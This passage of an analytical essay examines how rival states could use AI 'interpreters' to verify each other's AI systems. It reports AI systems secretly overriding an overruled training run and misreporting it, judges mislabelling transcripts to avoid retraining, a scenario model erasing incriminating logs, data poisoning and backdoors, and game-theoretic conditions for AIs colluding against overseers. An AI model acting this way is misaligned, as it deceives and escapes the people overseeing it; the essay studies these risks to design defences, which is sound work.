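The conflict is worse when secrets are close to what the inspectors need to see. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors in a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors of a general-purpose AI model might need its algorithms, training data and details of how the state uses it, all of which could expose military weaknesses and industrial secrets.

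Daley is more hopeful about monitoring computation, since a large training cluster is a visible industrial site. Even there he expects a vicious circle. A state that fears spying restricts access, so its rival has more doubt about its compliance and demands more access. AI analysis speeds this up because the software that spots a violation can also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records.

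The state that leads in AI has the most to lose. Daley discusses an agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Both states might want this warning if they expect any lead to be temporary. But if a large lead could bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the state behind would welcome monitoring and the leader would have little reason to take part. A may want a high threshold and be reluctant to open its data centres because it is ahead, and B might adopt both positions if it overtook A.

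### Proving compliance without revealing the network

Daley wants monitoring to separate proof of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn. Cryptographers have a strict version of this, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that such proofs are not always possible when checking the claim depends on an outside measurement or a human judgement.

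Their proof uses an enormous table with a row of random zeros and ones for every possible secret. The prover claims to know a row that is all zeros. A liar could pick any row and behave as if it were all zeros. The verifier can catch this only by checking the entries in that row, which requires knowing the secret, since the secret is which row the prover picked.

The result extends to debate. If both debaters know the secret, either can tell the judge. If only the honest debater knows it, there are still some claims it can't defend without letting the judge or the opponent recover the secret. The proof concerns a specially constructed problem, so it doesn't show that every inspection must leak. But in the running example, B's interpreter works directly on A's weights, so A has to rely on the data centre to stop it from sending the weights home. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026)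 points out that even honest argument within the rules can disclose information through the transcript.

Chiesa and colleagues also offer a way round the problem. If whoever makes the measurements digitally signs each answer, the prover can show in zero knowledge that the signed answers support its claim. Trusted hardware in the verified data centre could run agreed tests on A's network and sign the results, and A could then prove that the network passed without giving B's interpreter access to it. Both states would have to trust the hardware to sign only genuine results and keep its key secret. B would also be unable to look for anything the agreed tests miss.

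### When one interpreter is much stronger

If A leads in AI, it probably has the better interpreter too. *The War of Information* (Pesendorfer, 2006) models a contest between two advocates who can produce honest evidence, one of whom needs fewer resources to do so. At any moment, the losing advocate decides whether to produce more evidence or give up. The advocate who needs fewer resources persists for longer, which discourages its opponent.

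Suppose each side is equally likely to be right. A's interpreter gives up only when the judge puts A's chance of being right at 5%, while B's gives up as soon as B's chance falls to 45%. A then wins 90% of the time, and the judge is right only 59% of the time. If each interpreter persisted until its side's chance fell to 25%, each side would win half the time and the judge would be right 75% of the time. None of the evidence in the model is false, so the judge does worse only because B's interpreter stops looking so early.

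In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how language models cope with stronger opponents in four games. They rated the models using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They then used the trends to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

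| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate comes out best mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The gap there is also between the judge and the debaters, not between the two debaters. Backdoor Code is closer to a weak interpreter searching a stronger state's network. These estimates already assume that the overseer can use a chain of intermediate models, each checking a slightly stronger one. They are also extrapolations, since the strongest and weakest models on the list were only 274 points apart. More encouragingly for B, stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no harder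 to detect.

Other studies suggest that judges benefit when both debaters improve. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges' accuracy rose with the debaters' strength. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), further training of the debaters raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, while further training of a lone adviser made no difference. The commission can't assume it would also benefit if only A's interpreter improved.

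The newest large experiment also used equal debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. Most weaker AI judges had no comparable gain. When several similar AI judges deliberated, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The opposite happened in panels of different models, so a commission that used AI judges would have reason to mix American and Chinese ones.

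B's interpreter may not need to be as strong as A's. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics had to outperform the judge to be helpful, but they didn't have to outperform the other debater. The protocol by Li and colleagues would also protect an honest critic against a much stronger opponent, if small errors can't overturn A's case.

### Limiting or sharing interpreters

The commission could handicap A's interpreter, for example by limiting its computing power in the data centre. In Pesendorfer's model, raising the stronger advocate's costs helps the judge when the gap between the advocates is large, partly because the weaker one then persists longer. Raising the weaker advocate's costs always hurts the judge. A cap that binds both interpreters can still help, but only if they are very unequal. However, A could prepare its case for months at home, where no cap would apply.

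Handicapping A also fails if A knows whether it is guilty, as it would if it had built in a hidden objective. Pesendorfer finds that the chance of wrongly clearing a guilty defendant then depends on the accuser's costs, not the defendant's. Giving B's interpreter more computing power and time therefore looks safer, since it helps whether or not A knows the truth. The commission could also lower the threshold for condemnation, because the best burden of proof in the model favours the weaker advocate. A would object that it was being penalized for having better AI.

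A could instead share what it has. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. It could do so because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

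A strong interpreter is riskier to share, because a copy of it would give a rival a powerful AI. Bucknall and colleagues list this kind of help to a rival among the main risks of cooperating on safety, along with leaked secrets and backdoors in jointly built infrastructure. They think that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be safer to cooperate on. A could therefore give B its honeypots, its probes and a set of deliberately misaligned networks to practise on, but keep the interpreter.

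The two states could also both use copies of A's interpreter, run inside the data centre. Neither would have an advantage in skill and the weights would never leave, but B would be relying on an AI built by the state it was accusing.

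## Misaligned interpreters: AI systems that do not serve their own state

A state can't be sure that an interpreter will serve it, even if the state built it. Partisan interpreters slant evidence and exaggerate charges for their governments. A misaligned interpreter has aims that its government would reject, so it misleads its own government as well as others.

### Error, secret loyalty, tampering and the AI's own aims

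Honest AI auditors often miss hidden objectives, so a single wrong report may be a mistake and is weak evidence of misalignment.

An interpreter might instead serve the company that built it, or a faction within its own government. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, call this a secret loyalty, meaning that the model works for one particular party while seeming to behave normally. State A has reason to worry about this because its interpreter may well come from the same company as the inspected network. Condemning the network could ruin that company, so an interpreter loyal to the company might hide the truth even if A's government would rather know it.

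The rival state could also tamper with an interpreter, for example by altering its training data or recruiting an engineer. According to earlier research that Lamerton and Roger cite, about 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest models are far bigger, but such an operation could still be small enough to escape notice.

An AI can also end up with aims that nobody chose. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experimental Anthropic model that hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. In a risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it doesn't believe that the model has dangerous coherent goals, though it has seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

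### What each interpreter would report

Suppose A's training went wrong and the network has a hidden objective that A's government doesn't know about. The government wants an acquittal, but it would also want to be told privately that its most powerful system is defective.

| The interpreter is | State A's interpreter | State B's interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | Warns A in private and argues for compliance in public | Presents the objective to the commission |
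| Honestly mistaken | Misses the objective and reassures A | Misses it, or accuses the network of something else |
| Loyal to a developer or faction | Hides the objective from A to protect the company that built the network | Hides it from B because a faction wants to save the treaty |
| Loyal to the rival state | Argues A's case badly, so that the commission condemns | Reports that it found nothing |
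| Pursuing its own aims | Hides the objective if the network is useful to it | Hides the objective, or adds invented charges to start a quarrel |

The commission hears A's interpreter argue for compliance in every row.

### Advocacy or betrayal

A can't detect a betrayal by reading the case its interpreter makes in public, because A asked for a one-sided case. In the earlier example, the network failed two tests and passed three. A loyal interpreter and one that is shielding the network for its own reasons would both show the commission only the passes, but the loyal one would also tell A about the failures.

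A should therefore ask for a candid private report as well as a public argument. Suppose 20 of 100 disputes are over non-compliant networks, and a loyal interpreter privately warns A in 16 of those 20 and mistakenly in 8 of the other 80. It gives no warning in the remaining 76 disputes, only four of which are over non-compliant networks, so a report without a warning should lower A's estimate of the chance of non-compliance from 20% to about 5%. If there is a one in four chance that the interpreter is disloyal and never warns A, the same report should lower the estimate only to about 10%.

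B can use private questions too. An interpreter might exaggerate because B wants a condemnation or because the interpreter itself wants the two states to quarrel, and it would bring the same charge in either case. If B asked in private, an interpreter exaggerating on B's behalf would admit that it thinks a plot is only 40% likely, but one that wanted a quarrel would keep exaggerating, and B would have to check the evidence to discover that.

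*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a betrayal that looked like routine work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a research agent in a simulated AI laboratory, objected to a training run that would alter another model, and the project lead overruled it. Gemini then secretly changed the set-up so that the alteration had no effect, and reported in a summary that the run had finished without errors. It confessed when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the summary had left out any changes.

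Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Ten other models never intervened covertly in a total of 200 runs, and an eleventh did so once in 20. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, and Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The confession is encouraging for A, which could ask its interpreter equally pointed questions, such as which tests it ran but did not report. If the verified data centre logs every test, A can also check the answers against the logs.

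### When the interpreter is a relative of the network

A will want its best AI as its interpreter, and that AI may be the inspected network itself or a closely related model. Some researchers build such interpreters on purpose. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog* lists a December 2025 project in which Anthropic trained language models to answer questions about their own activations.

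If the network has a hidden objective, an exact copy of it has the same one. Suppose the copy protects that objective by never warning A about it, but is otherwise as accurate as a loyal interpreter. In 100 disputes, it gives a clean report on all 20 non-compliant networks and on 72 of the 80 compliant ones. A clean report should therefore raise A's estimate of the chance that the network is non-compliant from 20% to about 22%.

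A copy might not protect the network, since an AI with a hidden objective need not care about other AIs that share that objective. Experiments have mostly tested the milder possibility that models judge themselves or their relatives leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as proposed changes to a program. When a model rated its own code in a fresh conversation, a change that worked outscored one that didn't about 99% of the time, but this fell to 89% when the model rated the code in the same response in which it wrote it. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code containing a security hazard if it had just written the code.

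Telling a model that it was the author had little effect, and the bias was weak or absent when someone else had produced the action. A copy that examines the network's old records in a fresh session should therefore be less prone to this bias than a network assessing what it has just done. A could easily require reviews to be done this way.

AI judges can also favour related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far judges favoured models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The average bias score was 19.3% when the data came from a model derived from the judge, 8.9% when it came from another model in the same series, and 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't, and one Llama model marked its own answers down. Many of the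 effects were small. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its family's answers because they are better, so a fair test has to control for quality.

### Judges that dislike what will follow from the truth

Lynch and colleagues' experiments on mislabelling bear more directly on the commission's problem. An AI judge read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an instruction such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judge only had to state whether the model had followed the instruction, so the right answer was always no. The researchers told the judge that the developer would use every "no" to train future models not to refuse such instructions.

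Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of 90 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. In some of the reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then decided to answer "yes" to keep the behaviour from being trained away. The researchers then reversed the consequence, so that the developer would train against every transcript marked "yes" and a false "yes" would have discouraged refusals instead of protecting them. The error rates fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8.

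Judges from other companies made far fewer errors in the original version: 11.1% for GPT-5.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4 and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are more trustworthy in general, because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important. Other models might distort the truth when a different issue is at stake.

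A stricter definition of obedience cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a valid answer. Under the looser definition, Claude judges usually abstained when explicitly given the option, but their error rates still ranged from 4.4% to 26.7%. AI auditors that had run the whole investigation themselves behaved similarly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 made no errors.

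An interpreter could therefore misreport even if it didn't want to protect itself, simply because it disapproved of what the commission would do with the truth, such as halting or retraining the network. The commission could test for this by giving copies of an interpreter the same evidence but telling them different things about the consequences of a condemnation. If their findings differ depending on what they were told, the interpreter isn't basing its reports on the evidence alone.

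### Traits that pass between related models

An interpreter can share the network's aims without being a copy of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it produce unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on that material, and the student often acquires the trait too. The effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same original model.

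*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect largely to a single pattern in the teacher's activations. When the researchers removed this pattern while the teacher was writing, the student picked up almost none of the trait. The trait still passed to the student when they added the pattern to a model that had not been instructed to love anything.

Students can also inherit more worrying traits. Askin and Ustaomeroglu (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, study students that inherit a teacher's misalignment through seemingly benign data, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred backdoors. The student's trait may also differ from the teacher's. In tests with 30 colour preferences, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquired a related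 preference more strongly than the teacher's own. A could therefore miss a related objective if it checked its interpreter only for the one it suspected in the network.

State A might well use the inspected network to write training material for its interpreter, since developers often train models on other models' outputs. If the network and the interpreter were developed from the same original model, the interpreter could acquire the network's hidden objective from material that shows no sign of it. B's interpreter would face the same risk if both states had started from the same openly available model.

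The scope of the effect is less clear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. If that is right, A could reduce the risk by training its interpreter by another method. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also offers a way to identify inherited traits from the student's LoRA weight changes, without seeing the training data.

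### Testing an interpreter for loyalty

A could test its interpreter before relying on it, but secret loyalties are hard to find. Lamerton and Roger trained small Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations where the user already seemed to hold extreme views that favoured that politician, and almost never in others.

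The researchers then questioned the models using five techniques, without looking at the models' internals. When they assumed that the auditor didn't know whom the model served, every technique failed every time, even if the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, success rates ranged from 0% to 17%. An automated auditing agent also had trouble telling the loyal models from ordinary ones.

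On this evidence, A would have a better chance of catching an interpreter that served State B than one that served a domestic faction, because B is an obvious suspect. A could also test a list of possible masters and triggers. Testing 50 masters with 200 triggers each, using 20 conversations per pair, would take 200,000 conversations. A government could pay for that, but the search would fail if the right pair wasn't on the list. Tools that read activations might do better, but Lamerton and Roger didn't test them.

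Screening the training data worked better than questioning the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning samples of the data were. When one example in eight taught the loyalty, five of the seven samples with the highest rating did teach it. When only about one example in 32 taught it, one of the three samples with the highest rating did, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

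However, an attacker who prepares for the screening may get past it. In a stress test described in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses, and Claude could practise against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), each set contained up to 5,000 examples, and the harmful pattern emerged only from the examples taken together.

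The test deliberately favoured the attacker. Claude had full access to the monitor and didn't have to make its data resemble real training data. Screening is also only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. B's spies would rarely have full access to A's monitor, but an AI that A already uses to prepare training data might. A disloyal AI inside A's laboratory could therefore endanger the next interpreter more than a foreign intruder could.

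Retraining a suspect interpreter doesn't guarantee that it is aligned either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through bad training data and was then trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but when the prompt resembled the original bad data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned. An interpreter could likewise perform well on every practice network and fail on the real one.

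### Two AIs examine each other

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the leading American company, OpenBrain, has a misaligned model called Agent-4. A competitor, Elaris Labs, has a less capable but honest model called Elara-3. After a leaked memo causes alarm about Agent-4 in October 2027, the White House, suspicious of both models, orders each to evaluate the other's alignment.

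The Department of Energy sets up several copies of both models, isolated from all other copies to prevent collusion, and gives them each other's memories and logs. In a week, the copies run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. They decode each other's memories, set each other tasks and look for signs of intended deception. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned.

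But Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its logs, including evidence of its part in letting Chinese hackers steal it. It also draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious actions. The human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House decides it can't keep running an AI that is more likely than not misaligned, and shuts Agent-4 down. Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls.

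In China, researchers ask their own model, Deep-1, to help them interpret the published results. Deep-1 is secretly working with Agent-4 and encourages them to doubt the findings. Most of them remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two, and that the Americans condemned it for refusing to serve their ambitions. This explanation appeals to China's leaders, who already believe the United States wants to dominate the world.

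The writers decided in advance which model was lying, so the story can't show how such a test would turn out. It does expose a weakness in the commission's procedure, which is that the verified data centre can protect records of tests run there but not records that an AI had already altered at home. A would have to store its training and security logs where its own AIs could not change them, and start doing so long before any dispute.

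The American government could also act on an ambiguous result because it had authority over both companies. The commission would be asking State A to give up its most powerful system on similar evidence.

### Who checks the checker?

A could have another AI check its interpreter, but it would then have to trust that AI, or find a third to check it, and so on. However, A doesn't need a checker that is certain to be loyal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the interpreter is disloyal, and three other AIs check it. Each checker also has a 10% chance of being disloyal, in which case it vouches for the interpreter whatever it finds. A loyal checker catches a disloyal interpreter half the time and never accuses a loyal interpreter.

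If all three vouch for the interpreter and their loyalties are independent, the chance that it is disloyal falls to about 2%. If all four AIs came from the same flawed training and are loyal or disloyal together, the chance stays at 10%. More checkers help only if the same fault is unlikely to affect all of them.

One proposal is to end the chain with an older, weaker model that is probably incapable of sophisticated deception. Haiku 4.5 was useful in this kind of role when it screened training data. But a weak model is easier to fool, and in *AI 2027* China's older models cleared DeepCent-2. An older model may also be an ancestor of the network it examines, and if it wrote some of that network's training data, the two could share a flaw.

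Someone also has to decide that the older model is trustworthy, and that judgement usually begins with its developer. Outside review may not make it much more independent. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the independent evaluator METR worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future, which a commission would want from the start.

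It is better to stop at evidence that people can check for themselves, such as a honeypot that the commission can rerun. In its report, one of the auditors studied by Lynch and colleagues accurately described a model's refusal but then labelled the model obedient. Anyone who read the description could have corrected the label. The commission should therefore ask interpreters for the underlying evidence and draw its own conclusion.

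Even so, people can misjudge evidence they are able to read. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of april 2026* (2026), a research digest, describes a test on 11 AI safety projects whose code contained sabotage. The best AI auditor scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and humans with AI help did slightly worse. Activations are much harder to read than code, and an interpreter that protects the network won't hand over a honeypot that exposes it.

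The remaining option is to use interpreters that different developers trained separately. The results on favouritism and subliminal learning support this, since the effects weaken as models become less closely related. But developers everywhere train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the outputs of each other's models, so separately trained models may still share some faults.

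B's interpreter is likely to be the most independent check A has on its own interpreter. If B's interpreter were loyal to B, it would look hard for anything that A's had hidden, but it would also exaggerate what it found. If it were disloyal too, it might have its own reasons not to expose the hidden objective of A's interpreter.

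## Collusion between the two interpreters

If neither interpreter is loyal to its state, the commission can no longer count on either one to expose the other for that state's benefit. But the two won't necessarily work together, because they may want different things, distrust each other and gain more from betrayal than from cooperation.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion means joint behaviour that serves both interpreters at their states' expense. Suppose both interpreters have found a hidden objective in State A's network. Each tells the commission and its own government that the network has none, because it expects the other interpreter to do the same.

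The two interpreters could give the same reports without colluding. Both might have missed the objective, perhaps because they relied on the same kind of probe. This is shared error, and each interpreter would have made the same report working alone. Both governments might want the network cleared to save a treaty, so each interpreter would be doing what its state wants. Or each interpreter might have its own reason to protect the network, whatever the other did. Both would then be disloyal to their states, but with no bargain between them, the commission couldn't get them to disclose the objective by turning one against the other.

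Interpreters can also bargain openly. Opposing lawyers often agree before a trial on which facts are not in dispute. Two interpreters could similarly agree on which tests are valid while both governments read the whole exchange.

Interpreters plotting to hide the objective need four things. The first is a joint gain, an outcome that both prefer to what they would get by being honest. The zero-sum rewards in oversight debate are meant to rule this out. But a misaligned interpreter has a goal besides the verdict, such as gaining computing power, which the network could later share with both interpreters.

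The interpreters also need a way to coordinate, which is easy when the plan is to say nothing. Inventing the same false charge would be harder, because the details would have to match. They need a way to enforce the agreement, since either might gain by breaking it. Finally, they need to hide the agreement from two governments and a commission that may be logging everything they do.

### Silence or exposure

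A small game shows why the bargain needs enforcing. Each interpreter either stays silent about the hidden objective or exposes both the objective and the other interpreter's silence. The payoffs are invented and use whatever units the AIs care about. The payoff to A's interpreter is listed first.

| | B's interpreter stays silent | B's interpreter exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A's interpreter stays silent | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
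| A's interpreter exposes | 12, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the game is played once, A's interpreter does better by exposing than by staying silent, whatever B's interpreter does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B's stays silent, and 2 instead of 0 if B's exposes. The same is true for B's interpreter, so both expose and get 2 each, although they would have got 10 each by staying silent. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and here it benefits the commission.

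Repetition can undo this. Suppose the same two interpreters meet in dispute after dispute, and each stays silent until the other breaks the bargain, then exposes every time. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value now of one unit in the next dispute. It is lower if the AI is impatient or if there may not be another dispute. Permanent silence is worth 10 / (1 − δ). Exposing now brings 12, then 2 in every later dispute, which comes to 12 + 2δ / (1 − δ). Silence is at least as good when

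10 ≥ 12(1 − δ) + 2δ, or δ ≥ 0.2.

An interpreter that breaks the bargain gains 2 in the current dispute and loses 8 in every later one, so it needs little patience to keep quiet. The two might still not collude, because if each expects the other to expose every time, exposing every time is also an equilibrium.

The commission could use each interpreter for only one dispute and then retire it, so that the two have no future collusion to protect. Fixing the number of disputes has a similar effect in theory. Each interpreter would expose the other in the last dispute, so neither has anything to protect in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier dispute. But retirement doesn't remove the future for an AI that cares about what happens afterward. If both interpreters want the network to stay free for the next ten years, they still have a long-term reason to collude.

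### Paying an interpreter to talk

The commission could change the payoffs by rewarding exposure. For example, it could give an interpreter a bonus only if it exposes the objective while the other stays silent. Competition authorities do something similar when they offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess.

| Bonus for a lone exposer | Payoff from exposing a silent partner | Discount factor needed to sustain silence |
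|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 22 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 42 | 0.8 |
| 90 | 102 | 0.92 |

A sufficiently patient pair can still keep quiet, however large the bonus for being the only one to expose the objective. Paying every interpreter that exposes it, even if both do, works better. With a bonus of 10 each, both interpreters get 12 if they both expose the objective and 10 if they both stay silent, so they no longer gain from silence, however patient they are. In this game, any bonus above 8 is enough. The commission should pay only for evidence it can check, because otherwise the two AIs could invent plots and collect the bonus.

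The bonus is measured by how much the AI values it, and the state doesn't know what the AI wants. The state could offer things that are useful for many purposes, such as computing time, continued operation or a promise to preserve the AI's weights. It could also ask the AI what it wants. But an interpreter that answers honestly may reveal that it is misaligned, and it will expect retraining unless the state has already promised not to retrain it. Exposing the plot may also make the interpreter's government distrust it. If that lowers its payoff by 5, from 12 to 7, the interpreter does better by staying silent when its partner stays silent, even in a single dispute.

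An AI can't sue a government that breaks its promise of a reward. A state could make the promise more believable by publicly giving rewards in earlier cases, including staged ones, or by having the commission hold the reward. No state has a record of giving such rewards yet.

Even a credible offer might be too small. The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares such an offer to two extra paperclips for an AI negotiating with its peers over how to divide the galaxy. Whether an AI prefers the larger prize depends on its attitude to risk. If a plot has a 5% chance of bringing 1,000 units of resources and the state offers 10 for certain, an AI that values every unit equally expects 50 from the plot and joins it. If its satisfaction grows only with the square root of its resources, the plot is worth about 1.6 to it and the state's offer about 3.2,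 so it reports the plot.

### What economists know about bribed supervisors

Economists have studied a related problem inside firms. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model, an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would cost the worker money, and can hide it but not forge it. The worker will pay to keep it hidden. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. The owner can also reduce what the worker stands to lose, which lowers the bribe the worker would offer.

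An inspected network with a hidden objective is in the worker's position, and each interpreter is in the supervisor's. Suppose the network would give up as much as 15 to be cleared, and each state would pay its own interpreter 10 for proof of the objective. The network could outbid one state to bribe a single interpreter, but bribing two would take at least 20, which is more than it would give up. A second interpreter can therefore be useful even if it is just as corruptible as the first, provided both rewards are real and each interpreter can claim its own.

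Lowering the stakes could also help. Some of the AI judges that Lynch and colleagues tested mislabelled transcripts when an honest label would have led to retraining they opposed. If exposure led to close monitoring instead of deletion, the network would have less reason to offer a bribe, and a sympathetic interpreter would have less reason to accept one.

Bribery is also harder to arrange when the colluders hide information from each other, as they do in a 1997 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort. Each has a reason to misstate what it needs from the deal. A's interpreter may not know what B's wants, how long it expects to be in service or whether it is secretly loyal. This ignorance helps the commission, but much of it would disappear if the interpreters could read each other's networks.

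### Would very capable AIs cooperate anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks schemes for setting AIs against each other will fail once the AIs are far more capable than people. He argues that if twenty such AIs would all do better by cooperating, it takes some hubris to expect them to betray each other because humans arranged the payoffs to encourage it. The AIs could cooperate without sharing goals, as long as their goals are not exact opposites, because they would still have gains to divide.

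Yudkowsky argues that the AIs can cooperate because each can model how the others reason and make its cooperation conditional on theirs. Humans can't model the AIs that well, so they can't join the deal. If humans could, they wouldn't need to play AIs off against each other, because they could negotiate with just one. He grants that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but doubts they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones that come later. He also allows that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but thinks nobody can set an AI's goals that precisely.

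*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches a similar conclusion with less theory. It compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet far more often and understand each other far better. Each uses the tribe's secret offers as bargaining chips in other negotiations, and eventually the two powers make a deal without the tribe. On this view, alliances depend on who can bargain quickly with whom. One objection, raised in a reply to the essay, is that some AIs will probably be partly aligned with humans and could form their own coalition against the rest.

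Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks the fear that collusion is inevitable has led researchers to neglect a promising approach. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he restates an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can choose conditions under which collusion is a losing strategy even for a selfish and extremely capable AI. These conditions are often good engineering practice anyway. Someone who wants reliable answers would consult several different systems, have others criticise the answers, and give each system only the information it needs. The joint commission meets some of his conditions better than others.

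| Drexler's condition for disrupting collusion | The joint commission |
|---|---|
| Many participants | It hears only two interpreters |
| One defector can ruin the plot | Yes, if the defector has evidence that the commission can check |
| Participants with different histories and opposed aims | Rival states train them, though perhaps on much of the same text |
| Limited communication | The data centre can isolate them, but they hear each other in the debate |
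| One-off decisions and little view of others' actions | The same pair may meet repeatedly and hear each other's reports |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Both know who is judging and what is at stake |

In a reply to a critic in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler points out that his argument doesn't assume any limit on the systems' intelligence, though it does depend on what kind of systems they are. He has in mind fixed models that answer each question without remembering the last one, while Yudkowsky has in mind agents that pursue long-term goals and think hard about one another. An interpreter could be built either way, but its job makes it more like the agents Yudkowsky describes, because it has to look for deception in another AI. Yudkowsky regards AIs that reason about other minds as particularly dangerous to rely on.

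Drexler also claims only that some arrangements would resist collusion. The researcher davidad, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, takes an intermediate view that bears on the commission. In the discussion of his "open agency architecture", a plan for dividing powerful AI into separate parts that people can check, he finds Drexler's case convincing for large, carefully designed groups. For an unconstrained game between two players, such as debate, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the AIs become more capable.

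On this view, the two-interpreter hearing is close to the worst design, and adding interpreters from other states would improve it. Suppose each interpreter independently has a 20% chance of exposing a plot. Two interpreters would both keep quiet 64% of the time, while ten would all keep quiet about 11% of the time. The extra eight help because one defector with proof is enough to expose the plot. They would add little if they all came from the same developer, and they could make things worse under a majority vote, where a plot can survive a few defectors.

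### Bargains between AIs that can read each other

People who make a secret deal usually have to guess whether the other side will keep it. AIs might be able to check, because an AI's future behaviour depends on weights and code that another AI could inspect.

Game theorists have studied a simple version, in which each player hands in a program that can read the other's program before it moves. In the one-off game above, A's program could be: "If the other program is identical to this one, stay silent; otherwise, expose." If B hands in the same text, both stay silent and get 10. If B hands in anything else, A's program exposes, so B gets at most 2. Neither can gain by switching, so silence is an equilibrium even without repetition. Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of result a program equilibrium in 2004.

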